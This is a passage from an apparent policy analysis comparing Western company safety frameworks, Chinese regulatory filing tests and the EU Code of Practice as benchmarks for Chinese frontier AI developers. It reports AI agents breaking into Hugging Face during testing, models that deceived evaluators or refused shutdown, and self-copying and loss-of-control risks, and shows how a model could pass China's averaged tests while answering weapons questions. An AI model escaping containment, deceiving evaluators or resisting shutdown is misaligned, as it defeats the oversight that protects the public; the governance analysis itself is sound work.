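The companies' frameworks have started to become legal duties. Williams and Freund write that the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, and that SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. OpenAI published a separate document in May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. Unlike the company's own policy, this document depends on legal thresholds for computing power. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework.

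Illinois' SB 315 also requires independent audits, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found almost entirely missing from voluntary practice. They warned that such laws would matter only if authorities enforced them rigorously.

Reporting and auditing duties make it easier to find out what a developer does. By themselves, they don't specify how hard a classifier must be to fool or when a company must keep a model off the market. Anyone who wants to hold Zhipu to a standard on either point still has to rely on the leading Western developers' own practice.

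### What the 2026 index measured

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most detailed attempt to grade Western and Chinese developers on one scale. Its staff grouped the 37 indicators into six domains and gave the seven reviewers evidence on each, and notes on Chinese regulation. The reviewers graded the domains that matched their expertise and weighted the indicators within each as they saw fit. The institute then averaged the grades for each domain, and averaged the six results for an overall score, where an F is 0 and an A is 4.0.

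The grades are absolute. All nine companies could have earned an A, or all could have failed.

| Company | Overall score | Safety Frameworks | Risk Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
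| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Setting the benchmark at the leader rather than the typical company makes a great difference. Zhipu has the median overall score among the nine companies, so it would already meet a benchmark set at the median, which Alibaba would miss by 0.01 points. To match the leader, Zhipu would have to gain 1.78 points, more than the 1.34 points Anthropic needs to reach an A.

The median also depends on which companies are included. The institute wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, and Mistral is the only European one. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company had no top-ten model when the selection was made. Without those two, the median would be Meta's 1.32. If the institute had instead added Moonshot and MiniMax, and both had scored below Alibaba, the median would have fallen to Alibaba's 0.87. A standard for preventing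 mass harm shouldn't depend on which companies the institute chooses to assess.

On safety frameworks alone, the median grade is xAI's D. Five of the nine companies had published a framework by June, so even a median benchmark would have required Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to publish one, though not a good one. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". They judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with defined thresholds, an officer responsible for the policy and outside checks on whether the company follows its procedures.

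The index's overall score covers a lot besides catastrophic risk, including watermarking, user privacy, military contracts and whistleblowing policy. It also counts whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. A company could therefore raise its score without making it harder to build a weapon with its model. Zhipu's best grade was a C- for current harms, but it got an F for risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability tests. The grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks are a better guide to catastrophic-risk safeguards than the overall score.

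Even those grades reflect only what the reviewers could see. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little, and that it can't verify companies' claims. Alibaba's F in risk assessment means the public record contains almost nothing to assess.

### Disagreements among the leaders

The leading Western developers don't share a single standard, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic disagree on which risks to include. All three have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that can speed up or automate AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have one for cyberattacks. Anthropic removed references to cyber operations from its policy in February 2026, about six weeks before it published its findings on Mythos. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no reason, and guess that it may have come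 to see these risks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A benchmark based on Anthropic's list alone would give Moonshot no credit for reducing the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The developers also differ on manipulation. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for it. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Yet the document OpenAI wrote for regulators a year later does cover harmful manipulation, so the list of risks it uses for legal compliance differs from the one it uses internally.

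Supporters might base the benchmark on what the policies share. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies components that recur across twelve published policies, none of them from a Chinese company. A standard limited to shared elements would require less than any of the three leaders does, and it would lose an element whenever one of them dropped it.

It seems better to set the benchmark for each hazard at the most effective safeguard that any developer has shown to work at a tolerable cost. Anthropic has accepted a version of this for itself. It promises a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they are more effective, provided the cost is comparable. Perhaps no company yet meets the combined standard, but each part would be something that at least one company already does.

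### The retreat from pause pledges

In 2025 a version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model past a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. The company had implied that it would otherwise pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped while competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report a second reason, that the old rule discouraged the company from admitting a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean very costly safeguards or a halt.

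How much changed is disputed. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky accepts that readers could easily have read the policy as a binding promise to pause, and holds Anthropic responsible for that. A critic in the online discussion of that piece replied that the text was plainly presented as unconditional, and that making it conditional was a massive change. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

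The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that other developers had also weakened their commitments. They said OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has also backslid. In 2025, METR still listed conditions for halting development among the common elements of these policies.

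The leading Western developers have therefore retreated from the part of the benchmark closest to the Seoul signatories' promise to stop. DeepSeek's December policy, which sets conditions for releasing L3 weights, is arguably as firm on this point as anything Anthropic now promises, partly because the Western developers have weakened their own commitments.

Williams and Freund offer the best reply. They point out that Anthropic has not lowered any existing protection and has weakened only its commitment to stronger ones in future. The changes therefore undermine a benchmark based on the companies' promises about later models, but not one based on safeguards already in operation.

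The leading developers' reason for the retreat also supports including Chinese developers. Google DeepMind writes that some of its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. If that is right, Zhipu's safeguards affect how well Google DeepMind's protect society, and exempting Zhipu would give the leading developers another excuse to relax their own.

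### Failures by the leaders

A Chinese developer could fairly ask why it should copy companies that have lost control of their own systems. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Chinese developers have disclosed no comparable incident, but they have no duty to tell the public about one.

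The breach showed that classifiers monitoring customer use can't prevent damage a model does before customers have access to it. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and many of Google DeepMind's checks come before external deployment. DeepSeek's policy may have the same weakness.

OpenAI responded by changing its practice. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the incident and the early evidence about Astra had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. By 18 November the company had published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which outlines safeguards from sealed test environments during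 research, through monitoring of internal use, to protections for the public release.

The incident is a good reason to add containment during training to the benchmark, but not a reason to drop biological classifiers, which had nothing to do with the failure. It also makes it harder to treat matching the leading developers as proof of safety, since a company that had copied OpenAI's safeguards exactly in June would have had the same gap.

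The index's best grade was a C+, which also counts against using the leading developers' safeguards as the benchmark. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. But British safety law treats good practice as only a starting point for hazards on this scale. By that reasoning, Zhipu should at least match the leaders' safeguards, and Anthropic should also do more than it does now.

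### A fixed level of protection

If the benchmark is the leading developers' current safeguards, the companies it is supposed to govern can lower it. Suppose Zhipu publishes a model that reaches Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, with few safeguards. When Google DeepMind decides whether its own model is safe to deploy, it may consider that a similarly capable model is already available with weaker protections, and conclude that its deployment adds little risk. It could then release its model with weaker safeguards than it would otherwise have needed, which would lower the standard for Zhipu's next model.

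A fixed level of protection avoids this. For example, Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model reaches the lower biological threshold make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing its weights. Zhipu could know that standard in advance, and it wouldn't drop when a competitor weakened its safeguards. Developers would also have some choice in how to meet it, so a developer of open-weight models could try removing dangerous knowledge from the model.

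The baseline for measuring risk also has to stay fixed. Google DeepMind measures how much a model helps an attacker compared with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic suggests the best models of 2023 as a baseline for its higher biological threshold. DeepSeek's relative levels have no fixed baseline. Under a fixed baseline, a model that gives a novice serious help with a pathogen still exceeds the threshold after ten rivals have published equally dangerous models. The eleventh model may add little risk, but if every developer reasons that way, none of them ever has to restore the protection.

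It would be a mistake for the benchmark to specify particular tools, because attackers learn. A classifier that stopped most jailbreaks in 2025 might stop few in 2027. Anthropic partly deals with this by promising protections at least as robust as its first generation of classifiers, which it expects to improve. The same approach could work for the whole benchmark. It would rise when a developer showed that a better safeguard was affordable, but it would not fall because a leading developer had abandoned one.

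The difficulty is deciding what counts as a strong enough argument. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that thresholds are rarely quantitative. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, similarly complains that it is unclear how much assurance would suffice for OpenAI's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

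The developers currently mostly decide for themselves. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and senior management can override it. If DeepSeek adopted the fixed level, its internal ethics committee would be in much the same position.

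## The case for Chinese regulatory requirements

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause, but a Chinese company can't rewrite the rules of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's change as a reason to put such commitments into binding regulation.

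The Chinese rules also apply before launch, and a company knows in advance what scores its model needs. If the company doesn't comply, officials in Beijing can keep its service off the Chinese market. No foreign grader or regulator has that power, so on this view anyone judging a Chinese developer should start with China's requirements.

Chinese officials describe the rules as part of a wider effort to keep AI under control. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that China was improving its laws, policies and ethical norms so that AI would be "safe, reliable and controllable". Guo also said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that China wanted the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI. He didn't claim that other countries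 should adopt Chinese rules. The official position is therefore compatible with an international benchmark, and the domestic rules would apply at least until one exists.

### How a company files a model

The Cyberspace Administration's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They cover public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, a description broad enough to include any popular chatbot. As Zhang and colleagues explain, Article 17 requires the provider to pass a security assessment and register its model before release. Under Article 4, the provider has to show that the model upholds core socialist values, doesn't discriminate, deals fairly in commercial matters, respects people's rights, and is transparent and reliable enough.

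The standards committee TC260 set out how to do the assessment in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes this document as the standard for the Article 17 assessment. A company preparing to file goes through these steps:

1. It runs the assessment itself or hires an outside agency.
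2. It checks its service against every provision on training data, the model, safety measures and test materials. It marks each one "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and supplies evidence for each pass.
3. It explains any failure. If it has used a different measure from the one in the document, it can try to prove that the measure has the same safety effect.
4. It concludes that it meets the requirements fully, partially or not at all.
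5. If it did the work in-house, its legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for the legal review all sign the report.
6. It submits the report with its filing.

The third step resembles the British approach, which lets a firm depart from good practice if it controls the risk at least as well. The signatures also give senior people a personal reason to care whether the report is accurate, and few voluntary frameworks do this.

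Once the service launches, the company must monitor it, handle complaints, and repeat its in-house assessment after an important update. Under the 2024 document, it also had to take measures such as suspending users who entered prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day.

The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 generative AI services that had completed the filing by the end of 2024, so the procedure clearly works on a large scale. But the count doesn't measure how strict the procedure is, because it leaves out the companies that officials turned away or asked to try again.

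### What the model has to pass

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has carried over most of these requirements since 1 November 2025. Its full text, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information.
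- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or health.
- Five concern commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement and leaks of trade secrets.
- Seven concern the rights of individuals, such as privacy, reputation and physical or mental health.
- Two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine, finance and critical infrastructure.

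The company writes three banks of test questions, updates them at least monthly, and puts a random sample from each to the model.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Questions to refuse | 500 questions covering the first two groups of risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
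| Questions to answer | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third test prevents a company from passing the second with a model that refuses every question on a sensitive topic, such as Chinese history. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health.

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot this way. Its staff read 1,000 answers and find a listed risk in 62, so 93.8% are clean. Automated checks on another 1,000 find a problem in 71, so 92.9% are clean. The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%) and 9 of the 300 it should answer (3%). It passes all three tests. It would still have passed with 900 clean answers in each of the first two tests, 285 correct refusals and 15 mistaken refusals.

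The company also has to check its training data. It can't use a source if more than 5% of the content sampled from it is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that covers the first 29 risks. After filtering, people inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Automated checks cover at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of the data checked must pass.

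The test suits open-weight models in one respect, because the 2025 standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing. A company therefore can't raise its score by adding a filter to its website to catch bad answers. DeepSeek has likewise promised to test its models without its website's filters.

The figures have less legal force than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues call GB/T 45654 a recommended standard. The 90% pass mark is in its main text, but the refusal figures, which were requirements in the 2024 document, are in an appendix marked "for reference". The standard's practical force comes mostly from the filing system it supports, since a company that ignored it would need another way to convince the officials handling its filing.

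Another weakness is that the company writes the test questions itself, so it could make them easy or train the model on very similar ones. CSET, which translated the 2025 standard, doubts how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

### Would the test catch a dangerous model?

None of the 31 risks specifically concerns losing control of an AI system, or an AI system helping someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A company could write questions about weapons under terrorism or national security, and a careful one probably would, but the standard doesn't require it to.

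Even if the company includes such questions, the model can fail all of them and still pass. Suppose the company puts 20 questions about making biological weapons among the 2,000 that test whether answers are safe, and another 20 among the 500 that the model should refuse. Random samples would contain about 10 from the first set and 12 from the second. A model that answered every one in full, but did everything else perfectly, would pass with 99% on the first test and 96% on the second.

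An average makes sense for insults or factual errors, where a few lapses in a thousand answers do limited damage, but not much sense for pathogens, where one complete and accurate answer could be enough to cause serious harm. The test also covers only the model's replies to questions. The three question banks don't measure whether a model can break into a computer system when given tools and many steps, as a dangerous-capability evaluation might.

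The 2024 document mentioned catastrophic risk in one sentence of its general provisions. It told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But this sentence was in chapter 4, and the mandatory assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could file a complete report without addressing these risks.

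The 2025 standard doesn't include the sentence in its main text or list of risks. Zhang and colleagues call the 2024 document a draft of the standard, while CSET's translation presents it as final. If CSET is right, a warning that providers were already supposed to follow disappeared when the requirements became a national standard.

The warning may still matter for Zhipu, because TC260 lists the company among the organisations that drafted the 2024 document. Like the larger employers in the British hearing-loss case, Zhipu can't easily defend itself by saying it knew only about the risks on the official list.

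To comply with the Chinese rules, a company needs keyword lists, classifiers, staff who watch the service and a way to suspend users. Supporters can reasonably answer the complaint that the rules only concern content by noting that a company could use all of these tools against someone asking about pathogens. The authorities have also shown that they are willing to set numerical pass marks for AI models, while the Western developers' thresholds are rarely quantitative. So China has much of what it would need to address catastrophic risk, although the binding rules don't yet require companies to use it for that purpose.

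### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese authorities deal with catastrophic risk mainly in a separate, non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration.

The first version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), was already fairly specific. It warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that attackers could use it to find and exploit software flaws automatically. It added, under ethical risks, that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans.

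To address these risks, TC260 said developers should keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training data. Moonshot did something similar with cyber material two years later. TC260 also said developers should remove features that people might abuse and get better at tracing what customers use their systems for. It proposed registering systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity and requiring safety protection throughout their life cycle. This would have tied requirements to how powerful a system is, which the Interim Measures do not do.

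Version 2.0, from September 2025, went further on weapons and open models. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) note that it warns that developers could lose control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that extremists could obtain that knowledge through AI systems. They call this warning perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably absorb knowledge with both civilian and military uses during training.

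To address loss of control, version 2.0 proposed circuit breakers and a "one-click" way to stop a system in extreme situations, with humans keeping the final decision. It also contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, including the risk that criminals could use them to train malicious models. In response to these risks, it recommended only a more thorough assessment of how flaws spread from open models to the products built on them. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. Finding a model's flaws does little to stop criminals from misusing the things it does well.

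Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, an assessor would choose the level based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. These levels could support something like capability thresholds, but "level of intelligence" is only one of the three factors, and it's broader than a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

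TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice on the state news agency's website, says the new version updates the list of risks and adjusts the technical and governance measures. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, says the largest structural change is that AI agents and robots now have their own entries among the risks of using AI.

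An appendix to version 3.0 sets out how to manage an agent from start to finish. The organisation running the agent should give it a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk actions. When retiring the agent, the organisation should cancel its credentials and stop any processes still running. These measures address some of the ways the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could have been better contained, although TC260 also wrote them for agents in ordinary use.

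Version 3.0 also discusses real cases of models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down. It describes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test a system under supervision, with entry criteria for each sector and conditions for exempting companies from liability. Version 2.0 already had five risk levels, although OhmyNews lists them among the additions. The new part seems to be the plan for individual industries to write detailed rules based on those levels.

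Officials acknowledge that testing hasn't caught up. Wang Zhiwei works at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, which helped prepare version 3.0 of the framework. He said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, that there were urgent gaps to fill in regular specialist testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Another expert, whose institute worked on the document, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Several Western developers still face no comparable spot checks.

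The framework covers so many risks that including one is weak evidence that it is a priority. OhmyNews notes that version 3.0 also lists foreign export controls that cut off supplies, threats to ideological security and damage to cultural diversity. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and argue that political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, a pattern they don't expect to change.

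An article by the State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, supports their reading on politics but suggests that cyberattack now ranks high too. According to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, the first of his six AI risks is harm to political security and the second is cyberattack. He says models such as Anthropic's Mythos endanger China's critical infrastructure by making attacks cheaper and easier. The other four risks are leaks of secrets, technological monopoly, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. None of the six headings concerns biological weapons or AI that escapes human control.

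### When guidance becomes binding

Companies are not legally required to follow the framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as a governance "toolbox" and notes that the Cyberspace Administration has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI. The agency has kept its influence through TC260's annual updates.

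The usual reply is that Chinese guidance turns into rules quickly. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect within about nine months of that. Ten days after version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for classifying and grading risks. It also has a working group on AI safety to write further standards. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would.

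The authorities can also act quickly against an unpredictable AI agent without a new standard. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies over data security, and that the national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand instructions and delete important emails or production data. But the restrictions applied to users and came after the agent had spread, so they are a poor model for handling a risk that could cause irreversible harm the first time it appears.

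The labelling standards are good evidence that guidance can become binding, but they concern content, where the authorities were already most active. The record on catastrophic risk is mixed. Between 2024 and 2025, the warning about biological weapons moved from a document that companies used for filing to guidance that they may ignore. The case would be more convincing if TC260 issued a standard with a biological or cyber threshold and a consequence for crossing it.

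Lawmakers made a small change to national legislation in October 2025, amending the Cybersecurity Law to add language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight. The amendment gives AI safety a firmer legal basis, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's current measures still mainly target content and security problems.

China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, and several groups of scholars have written drafts. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law that would require providers to assess risks before and during deployment and manage them through a system set up in advance. Zhang and colleagues think this captures some key features of a frontier safety framework. Experts writing in *Science*, including some from DeepSeek and Alibaba, have also called for a single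 AI law to make the existing rules clearer and more consistent. None of these proposals is binding until the legislature acts, but they show that some Chinese companies and scholars would welcome a clearer legal standard.

### Models outside the filing system

A dangerous model might never need to go through the filing. The 2024 document defines a generative AI service as one for the public within the People's Republic of China, and the Chinese term it uses excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A model offered only to customers in Europe would seem to fall outside that definition. The 2025 standard leaves out the words about location, but it still supports the same filing system.

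The requirements are harder to apply to open weights. Both documents define a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive interface, a programming interface "etc." A company that uploads weights for others to run doesn't obviously do either, though "etc." leaves room for argument. Someone who downloads the weights and launches a chatbot in Shanghai would need to file, but someone who launches one in São Paulo or uses the weights privately to plan an attack would not.

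Supporters can reply that this gap is smaller than it looks, because the leading Chinese developers also want to sell to Chinese users. If Alibaba offers the same Qwen model in a domestic app, it has to file that service. The 2024 document also required anyone building a service on another company's foundation model to choose a filed one, which gave developers that wanted Chinese customers a good reason to file. The section on models in the 2025 standard no longer includes that requirement.

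The reply also depends on timing. A developer could publish weights in January and file its domestic service in March. By then copies would be worldwide, and the Cyberspace Administration couldn't recall them. The commerce ministry's proposed export ban might close part of this gap, at least for models that can attack critical infrastructure. TC260 had already told developers in the 2024 framework that models provided abroad should comply with export controls.

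Internal use is outside the filing system too, because the filing requirement applies when a company plans to offer a service to the public. The standard does require some earlier precautions, including code security audits, checks for backdoors, and separate systems for training and running a model. But these are meant to prevent leaks and improper access. A company could follow all of them and still give a highly capable agent unrestricted access to the open internet during training.

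### Grading a company within its own law

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had notes on Chinese regulation, but their two comments about Zhipu are in tension. They attributed the company's rating largely to its regulatory environment, but also criticised its reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity".

A filter required by the Cyberspace Administration of China protects people just as well as one that a company installs voluntarily. A grader who wants to know how safe a model is should therefore give Zhipu credit for both.

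The second comment is right about everything else. No Chinese rule prevents Zhipu from testing whether GLM can help a novice make a pathogen, or from publishing a framework that sets thresholds. DeepSeek operates under the same rules and has published such a framework. Zhipu might say that it was waiting for an official standard to avoid building the wrong tests. That would be a fair reason to delay work on a minor risk, but it's a weak one here because TC260 has warned about biological weapons in every version of its framework since 2024, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests that Zhipu could run now.

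A company that relies on guidance should at least follow it. Zhipu could earn credit under the Chinese benchmark by showing how it removes weapons material from its training data, how it would shut a system down in an emergency, and which of the five risk levels it assigns to each model. A reviewer could check these things without using Western standards.

### Adding capability tests to the filing

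Zhang and colleagues, a group mainly from Chinese universities, propose addressing catastrophic risk through procedures China already has. They start with its emergency-response system. In February 2025, the National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That April, Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI. In September, TC260 issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, which sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels.

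Chinese law divides an emergency into four phases, and the proposal assigns measures to each:

- In prevention and preparedness, developers adopt frontier safety frameworks, share information about threats and set up channels for reporting to the government.
- In monitoring and early warning, they test regularly for dangerous capabilities and watch for suspicious requests. Companies that rent out computing power look for signs of AI systems copying themselves.
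- In response and rescue, developers restrict or suspend access to the dangerous model, including within the company.
- In recovery and reconstruction, they investigate what went wrong without seeking to punish anyone, revise their policies and rehearse for the next incident.

The first two phases would change the filing procedure. At present, a company keeps documents on its training data, data labelling and monitoring plans, and its model has to pass tests for the 31 risks. The proposal would add a frontier safety framework to the documents and catastrophic risk to the tests. In the framework, the company would have to set several thresholds above its current model's abilities and state what it would do if a model reached each one. It could use the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations for the tests.

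The paper compares this with China's earthquake warning system, which monitors seismic activity so that people can act before the worst damage. It defines an AI catastrophe as an event that would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. This definition is in line with the most serious tier of China's plan for natural disasters, so regulators wouldn't need to adopt a foreign one.

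China also has some experience testing for such risks. In a November 2025 report on fifteen Chinese coding models, CAICT rated two as high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without technical training could use the models to produce complete attack code. Western developers run similar tests of whether a model gives significant help to a novice, so the proposal would mostly give legal consequences to work that state researchers have already begun.

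If the authorities adopted the proposal, the Chinese and Western benchmarks would become much more similar, and the Chinese one would have the advantage of being binding. Its strength would depend on who set the thresholds. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether companies would choose their own, as under California's SB 53, or regulators would specify them. Companies could set lax thresholds, as they can under the Seoul commitments, while regulators might set a test that soon became outdated.

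The paper acknowledges other limits. Capability tests work best for dangers that someone has anticipated, and a company that audits itself may underreport. The proposal would also have the same gaps as the filing system, because a requirement attached to a public service in China won't necessarily cover a model that a company releases only as a download. TC260's first framework proposed registering systems by their computing and reasoning capacity, which suggests a way around this. A duty that began once a model reached a certain capability would apply to Zhipu whether it launched a chatbot, published the weights or kept the model for its own engineers.

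## The case for an international standard

Even if Beijing adopted a duty based on capability, foreigners would still have to trust Chinese officials to set the right threshold and enforce it against their own leading companies. If the benchmark were instead based on what Anthropic and OpenAI do, Chinese companies would have to accept their competitors' practices as the model. Supporters of an international standard hope to avoid both problems with a text that neither Washington nor Beijing wrote alone.

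An international standard could apply to American and Chinese developers on the same terms, which matters a good deal in China. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanges on model evaluation, red-teaming and incident reporting, but she says China won't accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In a post before talks in September 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV similarly said that Washington must first prove that any rules are equally effective against American companies, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

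A shared standard would also make it harder to dismiss a safety demand as protectionism. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recounts that after Moonshot released Kimi K3, people in Washington argued over whether Chinese companies had copied capabilities from American models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions, and China's commerce ministry complained of double standards. Amid such disputes, an American request that Moonshot withhold its weights would look like an attempt to protect OpenAI's sales, even if the biological risk were real. Moonshot would have less reason to complain about a standard that OpenAI also had to meet.

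Each government could enforce an international standard at home. International aviation works roughly this way. The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, adopts minimum safety standards, and each country licenses its own airlines under national law. Similarly, the Cyberspace Administration of China could enforce the standard on Zhipu, so no foreign official would have to give the company orders.

US and Chinese rules leave a gap that a shared standard could fill. The Center for American Progress reports that Washington exempted Chinese open-weight models from the unpublished "voluntary framework" it created under a June 2026 executive order. China's filing system may not cover models released only as downloads. A Chinese developer could therefore publish powerful weights without going through either process.

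### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The most detailed candidate is the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and other interested parties. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, was one of the chairs.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with catastrophic risk, and it applies only to models "with systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable ones. A company that signs this chapter agrees to do the following:

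1. Write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
2. Assess at least four risks for each model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.
3. Define measurable levels of risk in terms of the model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached.
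4. Test the model and bring in qualified independent evaluators. The company may skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator.
5. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin, and go ahead with development, release or use only if it is.
6. Send the AI Office a report on the model that explains this decision.
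7. Monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five if there has been a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the weights.

The fifth step is close to the Seoul signatories' promise to stop, but under the Code a regulator sees the reasoning. The third step is the weak point because each company defines its own levels, as under the Seoul commitments. The AI Office can challenge levels that are too lax, but the Code doesn't give it a numerical threshold to enforce.

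DeepSeek's December 2026 policy covers almost the same four risks as the Code. Like the Code, it calls them systemic and requires a margin before the company can release the weights of its strongest models. DeepSeek may have been preparing for European enforcement, although the resemblance doesn't prove it. At the least, a leading Chinese developer has found much of the Code's structure usable.

### Which Chinese models the AI Act reaches

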